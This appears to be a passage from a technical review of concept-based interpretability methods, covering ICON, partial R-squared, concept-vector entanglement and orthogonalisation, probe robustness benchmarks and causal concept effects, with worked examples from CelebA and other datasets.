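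Some balanced test sets are impossible to build. Rane and colleagues studied a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. For each of eight concepts, they tried to build a test set in which the concept no longer correlated with age, and they failed for two. One was employment status, which they could not balance because the youngest age groups included no retired people. A linear probe had ranked employment status highest after age, so it was the concept that most needed testing.

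### Partial R²

Regression can hold many attributes fixed without an exact match for every combination. It does so by assuming that their effects add up. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in some quantity, such as the class score or an activation, that a regression explains. The partial $R^2$ of an attribute, as Rane and colleagues define it, is the loss when the regression no longer includes that attribute:

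$$R^2_{\text{partial}}(k) = R^2(\text{all attributes}) - R^2(\text{all except } k).$$

The partial $R^2$ of Bald is the $R^2$ of a regression of the score on Male and Bald minus the $R^2$ of a regression on Male alone. (Some statisticians use the name for a ratio based on this difference.) For the classifier that responds only to gender, both regressions explain all the variance in the score, so the partial $R^2$ of Bald is 0, which is correct.

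Partial $R^2$ can understate an attribute's importance when another attribute is highly correlated with it, because it counts the variance they share toward neither. Wearing Lipstick and Heavy Makeup have a correlation of 0.82 in CelebA. If a classifier's score depended only on lipstick, makeup alone would still predict $0.82^2$, or 67%, of the score's variance. Removing lipstick from the regression would reduce the explained variance by only the remaining 33%. With a correlation of 0.99, the reduction would be 2%, and lipstick would look almost irrelevant although the score depended on nothing else.

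### ICON step by step

ICON, short for Independent Canonical Concepts, gives the shared variance to whichever attribute appears to contribute most. Rane and colleagues presented it in a 2026 preprint. It works on one layer at a time:

1. The auditor collects pictures with labels for every available concept and for the target, then rescales each label and each activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
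2. A method called partial least squares finds one weighted sum of the activations and one weighted sum of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible.
3. The auditor subtracts what this pair of sums accounts for and searches the remainder for another pair. The search stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between labels and activations.
4. For each pair, a regression of the activation sum on all the labels shows how much of the layer's variance the labels explain through that pair.
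5. The labels then enter this regression one at a time, starting with the label that has the largest squared weight in the pair. Each label gets credit only for the variance that the earlier labels left unexplained.
6. Adding up a label's credit over all the pairs gives its importance.

The importances and the unexplained share $\sigma^2$ add up to one:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(k) + \sigma^2 = 1.$$

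The output is only one number per picture, so there is only one pair, and the labels enter in order of their correlation with the score. In the gender example, Male enters first and explains everything, so Bald, which enters later, gets 0.

The target is deliberately included among the labels, so an attribute that is merely correlated with it usually receives less importance than the target does.

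### How ICON performed in tests

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial pictures of simple shapes, for which they knew the true importance of each concept. Of the 100 concepts in their pool, only 15 influenced the pictures. Another 60 were each correlated with one of those 15, at strengths from 0.2 to 0.6. They trained 90 small networks and gave every method 500 pictures and 30 concepts for each network. A method's error is the share of importance it assigns to the wrong concepts.

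| Layer | ICON's error | Error of the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier inner layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept's $R^2$ taken alone) |
| Last inner layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial $R^2$) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial $R^2$) |

ICON was clearly better inside the network, though it still misplaced a third of the importance at the earlier layer. Its main advantage was with the concepts that had no influence. As their correlation with an influential concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes gave them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON gave them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. The correlation did not affect partial $R^2$ either, but partial $R^2$ gave irrelevant concepts 3 to 7 times as much importance as ICON did, even when they were uncorrelated with anything. Partial $R^2$ also needed about 5,000 pictures to match the accuracy ICON reached with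 a few hundred.

The simulation is easier than CelebA in that the attributes that shape its artificial pictures are independent of one another and the misleading concepts are invisible. In CelebA photographs, bald scalps and beards are both visible, and they occur together.

The true importance at an inner layer also measures influence on that layer's activations, which is closer to what the layer encodes than to what the classifier uses. Concepts that were visible but unrelated to the target accounted for 72–84% of the true importance at the earlier inner layer, but 1–2% at the output. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier uses should therefore look at the output, where partial $R^2$ did just as well.

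In the next test, Rane and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions with no microscope lens visible, then pasted a lens into some of the melanoma pictures in the audit set. By varying how many, they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers at every correlation level. The share assigned by the probe rose with the correlation, up to 12%. TCAV scores for the lens stayed high with both pattern vectors and separator vectors. Pahde and Dreyer, who had recommended pattern vectors a year earlier, co-wrote this paper.

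The paper treats the lens's true importance as zero because the network never saw one in training. The lens's absence from training rules out a learnt shortcut, but an unfamiliar object pasted into a picture can still change a network's output. Comparing the scores of the same photographs with and without the lens would settle whether this happens here.

They also checked that ICON detects a shortcut when there is one. They trained networks with the lens in up to 90% of the melanoma pictures, and ICON's figure for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. Over the same range, the accuracy that these networks gained from the lens rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. But they audited every network on the same pictures, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30. The harder case is a network that uses the lens and is audited on pictures where lens and melanoma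 nearly always occur together, because ICON might then attribute the lens's contribution to the melanoma label.

Two experiments used brain scans, for which the correct explanation was not known. In one, a network separated binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. A network retrained on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking reached only 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports ICON's explanation, although the small improvement over guessing suggests that the scans may contain some signal besides sex.

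For the network that estimates age, ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and no more than 1% to any other concept. The probe also gave high scores to employment status, sex and household income. For the six concepts with a usable balanced test set, removing the correlation with age changed the network's average error by less than 0.07 years, and none of the changes was significant. A separate statistical test measured whether the prediction was still linked to each concept after accounting for age and the other selected concepts. It detected a link for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, but not for the three that only the probe had ranked highly.

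### What remains inseparable

Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to reduce false alarms when screening many concepts, but it can make ICON miss an attribute that the classifier uses.

Suppose a gender classifier adds 6 points for a male face, judged by features other than lipstick, and subtracts 2 points if the person wears lipstick. A man without lipstick scores 6 and a woman with lipstick scores −2, so lipstick accounts for a quarter of the gap between them. In CelebA, the correlation between lipstick and the Male label is −0.80. Partial $R^2$ at the output is then about 22% for Male and 2.5% for lipstick, and the remaining 76% is shared. ICON assigns the whole shared part to Male, which brings Male to 97.5%. An auditor would probably dismiss the 2.5% for lipstick, even though removing lipstick from a woman's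 face would raise her Male score by 2 points.

This will tend to happen with accurate classifiers in general. As predictions improve, the score follows the target label more closely, so the attributes that produced the score have less variance left to explain.

Rare attributes are also at a disadvantage because importance is a share of variance over all the pictures. If baldness added 8 points to the Male score, as much as being a man does, its importance at the output would still be only about 7%, because only 2.3% of the training images have the label. The average difference between bald men and other men would be the full 8 points, so both figures are worth reporting for a rare attribute.

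With near-perfect proxies, the convention can also credit the wrong attribute. If a classifier uses lipstick and the lipstick labels are accurate, lipstick will have the higher correlation with the score, and ICON will rightly rank it above makeup. But if the makeup labels are more accurate, makeup may have a slightly higher correlation and be credited with everything the two share. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't correct this. The auditor needs better labels, or pictures of people who wear one without the other.

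None of these methods controls for attributes without labels. CelebA has no label for jaw shape, so if a classifier relies on it, the methods will attribute most of its effect to the Male label, and perhaps some to any attribute that goes with a heavy jaw among men. ICON's unexplained share can be a sign that a label is missing. It was about 80% or more at every inner layer of the skin-lesion networks, and about 22% at the output of the network that estimates age. But a large share may also mean that the network encodes a labelled concept in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. Even when the share is small, the network may still rely on an unlabelled attribute that the labels happen to predict.

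## Whether a concept vector stands for its concept

In CelebA's training set, 11,890 photographs are labelled Wearing Necktie, and Zaigrajew and colleagues count 99.76% of them as also labelled Male. A concept vector computed from these photographs may point partly towards neckties and partly towards men. If a gender classifier's Male score rises along this vector, TCAV correctly measures the classifier's sensitivity to that direction, but it is a mistake to call the vector "necktie".

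Misnaming a concept vector is a different error from crediting a classifier with an attribute it doesn't use, although one often leads to the other. A misnamed vector causes problems even when the classifier does use neckties. Someone who removes the "necktie" vector from the activations to make the classifier ignore neckties may also remove some of the classifier's information about gender.

### Why attributes that occur together get similar vectors

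Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, call concepts entangled when their vectors have similar orientations. They measure this with the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. A value near −1 also indicates entanglement, since moving towards one concept then means moving away from the other.

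A pattern vector is the average activations with an attribute minus the average without it. In networks trained to recognise blond hair, the pattern vectors for CelebA's attributes fell into groups of similar vectors, with attributes associated with men in one group and those associated with women in another. Beard and necktie had similar vectors, while the vectors for mustache and makeup pointed in opposing directions. High Cheekbones, Smiling and Mouth Slightly Open also had very similar vectors, so gender isn't the only source of entanglement.

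A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each attribute moves the activations by one unit in a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others, and being a man moves them by three units. Men make up 99.8% of the people with neckties and 37% of the rest, a difference of 62 percentage points. The pattern vector for Wearing Necktie then has one unit of "necktie" and 0.62 × 3 ≈ 1.87 units of "man". By the same reasoning, the vector for Mustache has one unit of "mustache" and about 1.81 units of "man". Their cosine similarity is

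$$\frac{1.87 \times 1.81}{\sqrt{1 + 1.87^2}\,\sqrt{1 + 1.81^2}} \approx 0.77,$$

although neckties and mustaches have nothing in common here except the men who wear them. Wearing Lipstick gets about −2.3 units of "man", so its similarity to Wearing Necktie is about −0.81. The three units are invented, but the shares come from CelebA's labels. If gender moved the activations by only one unit, the similarity between necktie and mustache would be 0.27. The same photographs can therefore produce more entangled vectors in a network that separates men and women strongly, as a gender classifier does.

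To summarise entanglement in one number per concept, Erogullari and colleagues define the orthogonality of concept $i$ among $n$ concepts as

$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(v_i, v_j)|.$$

It is 1 if the vector is at right angles to every other concept vector and 0 if it is parallel or opposite to all of them.

### Forcing the vectors apart

Researchers usually compute each concept vector separately, so nothing discourages two of them from overlapping. Erogullari and colleagues compute them together and add a penalty for overlap:

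$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the vectors fit their concepts. In the second, each row of $C$ is a concept vector of length one, so $CC^\top$ contains the cosine similarities between all the vectors. The penalty adds up the squared differences between $CC^\top$ and the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is zero only when every pair of vectors is perpendicular. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary concept vectors, while very large values make the vectors perpendicular but may leave them unrelated to their concepts.

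The method made CelebA's concept vectors almost completely orthogonal in two networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, within 300 passes over the data. To check that the vectors still detected their concepts, the researchers tracked the AUROC, the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it. In most of their experiments, the average AUROC rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. Among individual attributes in VGG16, detection improved most for Pale Skin, worsened most for Young and hardly changed for Black Hair. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave both good detection and nearly perfect orthogonality, but detection dropped sharply at larger values.

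They also used the vectors to edit pictures. A diffusion autoencoder is an image generator that turns a picture into activations and can rebuild a picture from them. Adding the ordinary necktie vector to a face's activations gave the person a necktie, but sometimes also a mustache or glasses. The orthogonalised vector added the necktie with fewer of these side effects. The evidence is a few example pictures, with no count over many faces, so it illustrates the method without showing how often it works.

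A second experiment gives firmer support. Erogullari and colleagues pasted a timestamp onto 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and added white boxes to half of the timestamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. They then trained a network to recognise blond hair. At CelebA's usual share of blond people, about 93% of people in timestamped pictures would be blond, compared with 10% of the rest, so an ordinary timestamp vector should contain a good deal of "blond hair". When they removed this vector from the activations, accuracy fell significantly on clean pictures and improved only slightly on pictures that all had a timestamp. The network did well on both when they removed the orthogonalised vector instead. The experiment tests the classifier's output rather than the vectors' geometry, but it uses an artefact that the researchers planted and knew about in advance.

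The main objection to the method is that it forces concept vectors to be perpendicular whether or not the network represents the concepts that way. Right angles would be wrong for some pairs of CelebA attributes. A person with a goatee has a beard, so the vectors for Goatee and No Beard should point in partly opposite directions, and Bald and Receding Hairline are plausibly related. If the penalty makes these pairs perpendicular, their angles don't show how the network represents hair.

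Making the vectors perpendicular also doesn't determine which way they should point. In a network with one activation for baldness and one for gender, CelebA's proportions give pattern vectors of about (1, 0.60) for Bald and (0.05, 1) for Male, which are 56 degrees apart. Turning each vector 17 degrees away from the other makes them perpendicular, but the baldness vector becomes (0.97, 0.24), which still has a gender component. A classifier that responds only to gender would therefore still give baldness a TCAV score of 1.

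Orthogonality limits how much gender the vectors can contain in total. If 39 unit vectors are orthogonal to each other, the squares of their components along any single direction add up to at most 1, so their root-mean-square component along a gender direction is at most $1/\sqrt{39}$, or about 0.16. This helps when editing pictures, where a smaller unwanted component does less harm. It helps TCAV less, because TCAV uses only the sign of the derivative.

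As a safeguard, Erogullari and colleagues monitor detection performance and stop the optimisation if it falls too far, either on average or for any single concept. This should catch a vector that has drifted away from its concept entirely, but it would miss one that detects the concept through the attributes that accompany it.

### What high detection accuracy leaves open

A vector that detected only whether a person is a man would do well at detecting neckties, as it would with baldness. It would be right for about 81% of a sample in which half the people wear neckties. If the sample were balanced in the same way but included only men, its accuracy would fall to 50%, which would show that it doesn't detect neckties.

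Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built vectors that should have been wrong and tested how well they detected their concepts. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 148 kinds of object such as cars, horses and buildings. For each object, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on the activations of 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it.
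2. They ran this classifier on more pictures without the object until they had 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it.
3. They trained a second classifier to separate these 50 mistakes from the original pictures without the object.

The second classifier was trained without any examples of the object, yet it detected the object in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary vectors for sink and toilet, which often appear in the same rooms. For cars, visualisations suggested that the ordinary vector responded to vegetation and stretches of road, and that it did so much less after the researchers subtracted what it shared with the deliberately wrong vector.

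They conclude that much of the ordinary vector's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because they used the ordinary vector to select the training pictures for the second vector. Suppose the ordinary vector were a perfect car vector, and some pictures without cars scored highly along it because of random variation in the activations. A classifier trained to recognise those pictures would partly recover the same direction, and so would also detect cars. The result does show that a vector can get a good detection score for a concept even if none of its training pictures contain that concept.

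Another of their tests avoids this circularity by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with random images that don't contain the object, so roads no longer help to detect cars. The table compares several ways of computing the vectors. An outline vector is trained on masks that show where the object is, and a joint vector is trained on both masks and labels.

| Type of vector | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | Average similarity between concepts |
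|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary separator | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.09 |
| Pattern vector | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.21 |
| Joint vector | 81.5% | 54.4% | 0.06 |
| Outline vector | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.34 |
| Outline vector with the same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.06 |

Most vectors were little better than guessing once the backgrounds changed. Some of the drop may come from the artificial look of the new pictures, but the outline vectors lost much less accuracy on the same pictures. The ranking of the vectors also reversed, so an auditor who chose the vector with the highest ordinary accuracy would have missed the ones that were most accurate on new backgrounds.

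The last column is relevant to orthogonalisation. The joint vectors were among the least similar to one another, but they did worse on the swapped backgrounds than the outline vectors, which were the most similar. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that high similarity probably indicates a problem, but that low similarity does not rule one out, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. They also suspect that a penalty on similarity constrains the vectors enough only when it covers many concepts at once.

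These are objects in scenes, and swapping backgrounds can't separate a beard from a jaw in the same way. But Lucieri and colleagues found a comparable mismatch in their CelebA gender classifier. Their maps for Sideburns highlighted beards in general and never located sideburns, and their maps rarely distinguished goatees from mustaches. Yet detection accuracy was above 80% for every facial-hair attribute.

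A vector trained to detect sideburns could score well by detecting any beard. In CelebA's training set, about 27,000 images don't have the label No Beard, and about 9,200 have the label Sideburns. If nearly everyone with sideburns also has a beard, such a vector would be right for about 94% of a sample in which half the images have the label Sideburns.

Lucieri and colleagues, who judged these maps by eye, think the network learnt a general representation of facial hair, because telling one style from another wouldn't help it predict gender. If so, the layer might contain no separate direction for sideburns, and better concept pictures would not be enough to fix the vector.

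### Testing the vectors by removing them

SwordBench, the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues, measures how removing a vector affects other concepts and the classifier's task. It covers 39 CelebA attributes, with Male as the target, and the networks DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. Removing concept $j$ again means subtracting the part of the activations $h$ that lies along its vector $v_j$.

Cross-concept robustness measures how well the vector for concept $c$ still detects $c$ after the removal of whichever other concept does the most harm:

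$$\mathrm{CCR}(v_c) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(v_c \text{ after removing } j)}{\mathrm{AUC}(v_c)}.$$

AUC is the same detection measure as AUROC above. A value of 1 means that no other removal affects detection. Collateral damage is how much the gender classifier's accuracy falls when concept $c$ is removed from pictures that don't have it. Removing "necktie" from a picture without a necktie should change nothing, so the ideal value is 0.

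The table gives DINOv2's averages over the 39 attributes. AurA weights each activation by how well that activation alone detects the concept. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number has a simpler meaning.

| Type of vector | Detection (AUC) | Highest similarity to another concept | Cross-concept robustness | Collateral damage (percentage points) |
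|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a linear separator) | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression (a linear separator) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Pattern vector | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| AurA with a sparse autoencoder | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The difference between linear separators and pattern vectors also held for the other two networks. Collateral damage averaged 0.20 points for the support vector machine and 17.6 for pattern vectors in CLIP, and 0.32 and 11.3 in SigLIP. But pattern vectors detect attributes almost as well as the separators do, and Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that standard detection scores are poor substitutes for measures of entanglement and damage.

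Their own measures need some care too. After the removal of concept $j$, the detection score for concept $c$ is

$$v_c \cdot \big(h - (v_j \cdot h)v_j\big) = v_c \cdot h - (v_j \cdot h)(v_c \cdot v_j).$$

If the two vectors are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the score cannot change, so perfectly orthogonalised vectors would have a cross-concept robustness of exactly 1, whatever they stand for. In the benchmark, less similar vectors are more robust, partly because of this arithmetic.

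A vector can also have low collateral damage without standing for its concept. The vectors in the last row of the table have the lowest collateral damage, but they are almost identical across concepts, so they can hardly stand for 39 separate attributes. Removing a direction that the gender classifier ignores does no damage, whether or not that direction represents the intended concept, such as "necktie".

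SwordBench added watermarks to pictures, so the difference between the two versions was known exactly. It computed each vector from 500 pairs of pictures with and without a watermark. Putting the word "husky" over pictures of cats lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on SigLIP. Removing the support vector machine's vector failed to recover 39% of the lost accuracy, compared with 11% for the pattern vector. With the word "church" over goldfish, the figures were 69% and 19%. The support vector machine did best on CelebA but worse here, probably because each pair differed only in the watermark, so the average difference contained no correlated attributes. These percentages are based on very few pictures, since the test set has only 50 of each kind and the first watermark initially reduced the number of correct answers by about eight.

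### How much correlation a probe can tolerate

An auditor might want a rule for when correlation becomes dangerous. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, looked for the level of correlation at which methods stop recovering separate concepts. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, then varied how often positive sentiment occurred with a scientific subject. They trained linear probes on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely each probe's score followed the true label.

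The probes performed consistently up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two concepts and got worse beyond that, but they outperformed the study's sparse autoencoders up to 0.9. The researchers suggest that, with the best choice of method, correlated concepts may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete.

For CelebA, even the lower threshold of 0.5 would be a poor guide. In the training set, the correlation with Male is 0.18 for Bald and 0.33 for Wearing Necktie, but these figures are low only because the attributes are rare. In the balanced sets that auditors usually use to train probes, both correlations exceed the threshold, rising to about 0.64 for Bald and 0.67 for Wearing Necktie.

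The experiment was also simpler than CelebA because Mueller and colleagues raised the correlation for only one pair of concepts at a time, and their labels were correct by construction. A CelebA probe for Wearing Necktie has to separate neckties from short hair, beards and the absence of makeup all at once, using labels that contain errors. The level of correlation at which a probe begins to fail may also depend on the network and on how visible the concept is, so experiments on sentences can't establish that level for photographs.

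Mueller and colleagues also found that increasing the feature for one concept changed other concepts, even when the correlation was low. They took the sparse autoencoder feature that best matched a concept, increased it, and measured how much each concept changed at the model's final layer. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. At a correlation of 0.1, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder and the two models, so on average the other concepts together changed more than the intended one. When the researchers increased two features at once, the effects were almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features didn't interfere with each other even though each affected several concepts. The researchers suggest that optimising for orthogonal features may not recover independent mechanisms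 either.

### The same fault in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models don't need concept vectors, but they can also confuse correlated concepts because their training labels record whether a concept is present but not where it is.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher tested this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023) for the part of the model that predicts concepts. They used 11,788 photographs of birds, with 112 attributes such as bill colour, and about 50,000 pictures of German traffic signs, with 43 concepts such as colours, shapes and numbers.

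Their simplest test was to edit the concept out of a picture. After they removed a bird's bill, the model still predicted three attributes of the bird with high confidence. It remained confident about two of them even after they removed the whole head. The model evidently used the rest of the bird, which is possible because bill shape and plumage go together within a species. The test covers only one bird, so it shows that the error can occur but not how common it is.

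A wider test took pairs of concepts and compared the model's performance on pictures containing both or neither with its performance on pictures containing only one. A model that recognised each concept separately should do equally well on both groups. For strongly correlated bird attributes, the model did worse on pictures with only one of the two, while for strongly negatively correlated attributes it did worse on pictures with both or neither. Both results would be expected if the model predicted one attribute partly from the other.

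Such checks are hard to do on real data. Only 18 of the 903 pairs of concepts in the traffic signs had enough pictures of every kind. In the most correlated of these pairs, the numbers 1 and 2 (correlation 0.64), the model did worse on the number 2 when only one of the numbers was present, which suggests that it relied on the 1. Editing the signs gave the opposite result. Removing the 1 hardly changed either prediction, and removing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that correlations with other features are responsible. Editing tests more directly what the model responds to, so it deserves more weight where the two tests disagree.

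One experiment controlled the correlation exactly by using generated pictures containing two to four solid shapes. It increased the correlation between a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) in the training pictures, and tested the model on pictures in which the shapes were independent. Recognition of the torus never suffered, but recognition of the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there were fewer training pictures. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The model had apparently learnt the easier shape and used it to predict the other. Accuracy for the ordinary sphere, which wasn't correlated with either, was only 82.3%, so the correlation can also reduce accuracy for a concept that resembles the poorly learnt one.

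The 0.9 threshold is much higher than the 0.5 that Mueller and colleagues found for probes. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the gap, but the threshold changed with training-set size in the second experiment, so no single correlation can serve as a limit.

Heidemann and colleagues report promising first results from training a separate model for each concept and giving more weight to pictures that show only one of two correlated concepts. For Bald and Male in CelebA, men with hair would supply plenty of such pictures. The only examples of baldness without maleness would be the roughly 14 training photographs labelled both bald and female, and giving these more weight would also increase the influence of any labelling errors among them. Checking the result would be even harder, because if bald women are equally rare in the official test set, it has only one or two.

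## The causal effect of a concept on the classifier

An auditor who can alter photographs can test a concept's importance directly instead of inferring it from correlated examples. She can give the bald people hair, make everyone else bald, and record how the classifier's output changes. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed the average of these changes as the measure of that importance.

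Their opening example is a classifier that recognises bicycles. Cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in its training pictures, but the pictures are varied enough for it to learn to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing out the cars therefore barely changes its output, but many explanation methods would still list "car" as a reason for the prediction.

### Setting a concept and observing it

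Goyal and colleagues treat a picture $I$ as the product of a generative process $g$, which combines the concepts $C_0, \dots, C_k$ with random detail. The causal concept effect of $C_0$ on a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0=0)].$$

Here $f(I)$ is the probability the classifier gives to a class, and $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over pictures. The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets the concept to a value and leaves the other concepts unchanged. In CelebA, $do(\text{Bald}=1)$ would make everyone bald, including women with lipstick and men with full beards.

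Without the do-operator, the formula gives a different quantity:

$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0=0].$$

The difference in averages compares the classifier's average probability for people who happen to be bald, nearly all of them men, with its average probability for everyone else. The same difference, computed with class scores instead of probabilities, determines a pattern vector's TCAV score at the last layer.

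A classifier can depend on a concept even when the concept's average effect is zero. If glasses raised the predicted probability of Male by 0.1 for half of the people and lowered it by 0.1 for the other half, the causal concept effect would be 0. The average absolute change would be 0.1, which would reveal the dependence. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails for pairs such as Goatee and No Beard.

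### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues first measured the effect using pictures they could redraw exactly. Each picture shows a single bar, horizontal or vertical, in red or green, and a small network learns to predict the orientation. To find the effect of colour, they changed each test bar's colour but kept its position and width, then averaged the resulting changes in the network's output.

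When both colours were equally common in both classes, the effect was 0. They also report zero importance from TCAV, presumably counting a score that failed the significance test as zero. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars red. With enough training data, the network still made the same prediction for both versions of a bar, so the effect was again 0. The TCAV score for colour, however, was 1.0.

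| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | – | 1.0 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The two networks had the same TCAV score, although the 90/10 network ignored colour and the 99/1 network's output changed by 58 percentage points on average when the colour changed.

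The difference without intervention mostly reflects the labels. Suppose a perfect classifier ignores colour, and there are equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars. At 60/40, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so the difference is 0.20. At 99/1 it is 0.98. The measured values, 0.21 and 1.00, are close to these, although the second network did use colour.

TCAV may have been partly right about the networks with no measured effect, because it uses the class score before it is converted to a probability. If a change of colour lowered that score from 10 to 9, the probability would fall only from 0.99995 to 0.99988, and the measured effect would round to zero. Goyal and colleagues say only that the correlation "probably" misled TCAV.

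### Making counterfactual images

We can't redraw a photograph of a face by changing one setting in a program, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator, a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, $z$, and its decoder rebuilds a picture from $z$, the class label and a concept label. Changing the concept label while keeping $z$ and the class label fixed should change only the concept in the picture.

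Two methods use the generative model to estimate the concept's effect on the classifier. The decoder-only method generates two pictures from the same random $z$, one with the concept and one without it, and compares the classifier's outputs. The encode-and-flip method starts from a real photograph, generates a version with the opposite concept label, and compares the classifier's outputs on that version and the original.

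To test both methods on photographs for which the answer was known, the researchers pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, into pictures of bathrooms and showers. The table includes these results and those for the bars. "99/1" means that 99% of one class and 1% of the other had the concept.

| Test | True effect | Decoder only | Encode and flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
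| Bars, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Pasted object, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Pasted object, 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 |

The decoder-only estimates were close to the true effect, while encode-and-flip often missed half of the effect or more. One possible reason is that encode-and-flip compares an original photograph with a generated one, so flaws in the generated picture affect the result. In the decoder-only method, both pictures come from the decoder, so such flaws partly cancel.

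The pasted objects also show that correlation alone doesn't determine whether a classifier uses a concept. At 60/40, the true effect was 0.13 for the pasted object and 0.00 for the bars' colour. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks tended to ignore the object, and the effect was zero.

### Blond hair and the gender classifier

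For CelebA, Goyal and colleagues trained gender classifiers on subsets with different shares of blond women and blond men. The exact effect of hair colour was not available for comparison, so they approximated it by changing the hair colour in the test photographs with StarGAN, a separate image-editing network, and measuring how the classifiers' outputs changed.

| Blond among women | Blond among men | Effect (StarGAN) | Decoder only | Encode and flip | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
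|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 | 0.978 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.44 | 0.706 | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |

The causal effect and the TCAV score measure different things, so subtracting 0.049 from 0.755 in the first row does not give TCAV's error. The effect is a change in probability, while the TCAV score is a share of images and ignores the size of each change. A neutral result is 0 for the effect and about 0.5 for TCAV.

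The rows can still be compared. From 60/40 to 99/1, the estimated effect grows more than tenfold, while the TCAV score rises only from 0.755 to 1. TCAV puts the classifiers in roughly the right order, but its scores reflect little of the difference between them. The difference without intervention is in the same units as the effect, so the two can be compared directly. It is about three times as large as the effect at 60/40 and 0.23 higher at 99/1.

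None of these subsets matches CelebA as a whole. By the label counts, about 24% of women and 2% of men in the training set are blond, and the correlation between blond hair and gender is 0.31. If the subsets had equal numbers of men and women, the correlation would be 0.20 in the 60/40 subset and 0.56 in the 99/50 subset. The effect for an ordinary CelebA classifier may therefore be between 0.049 and 0.176, but this is a guess, because the subsets also differ from CelebA in their share of blond people.

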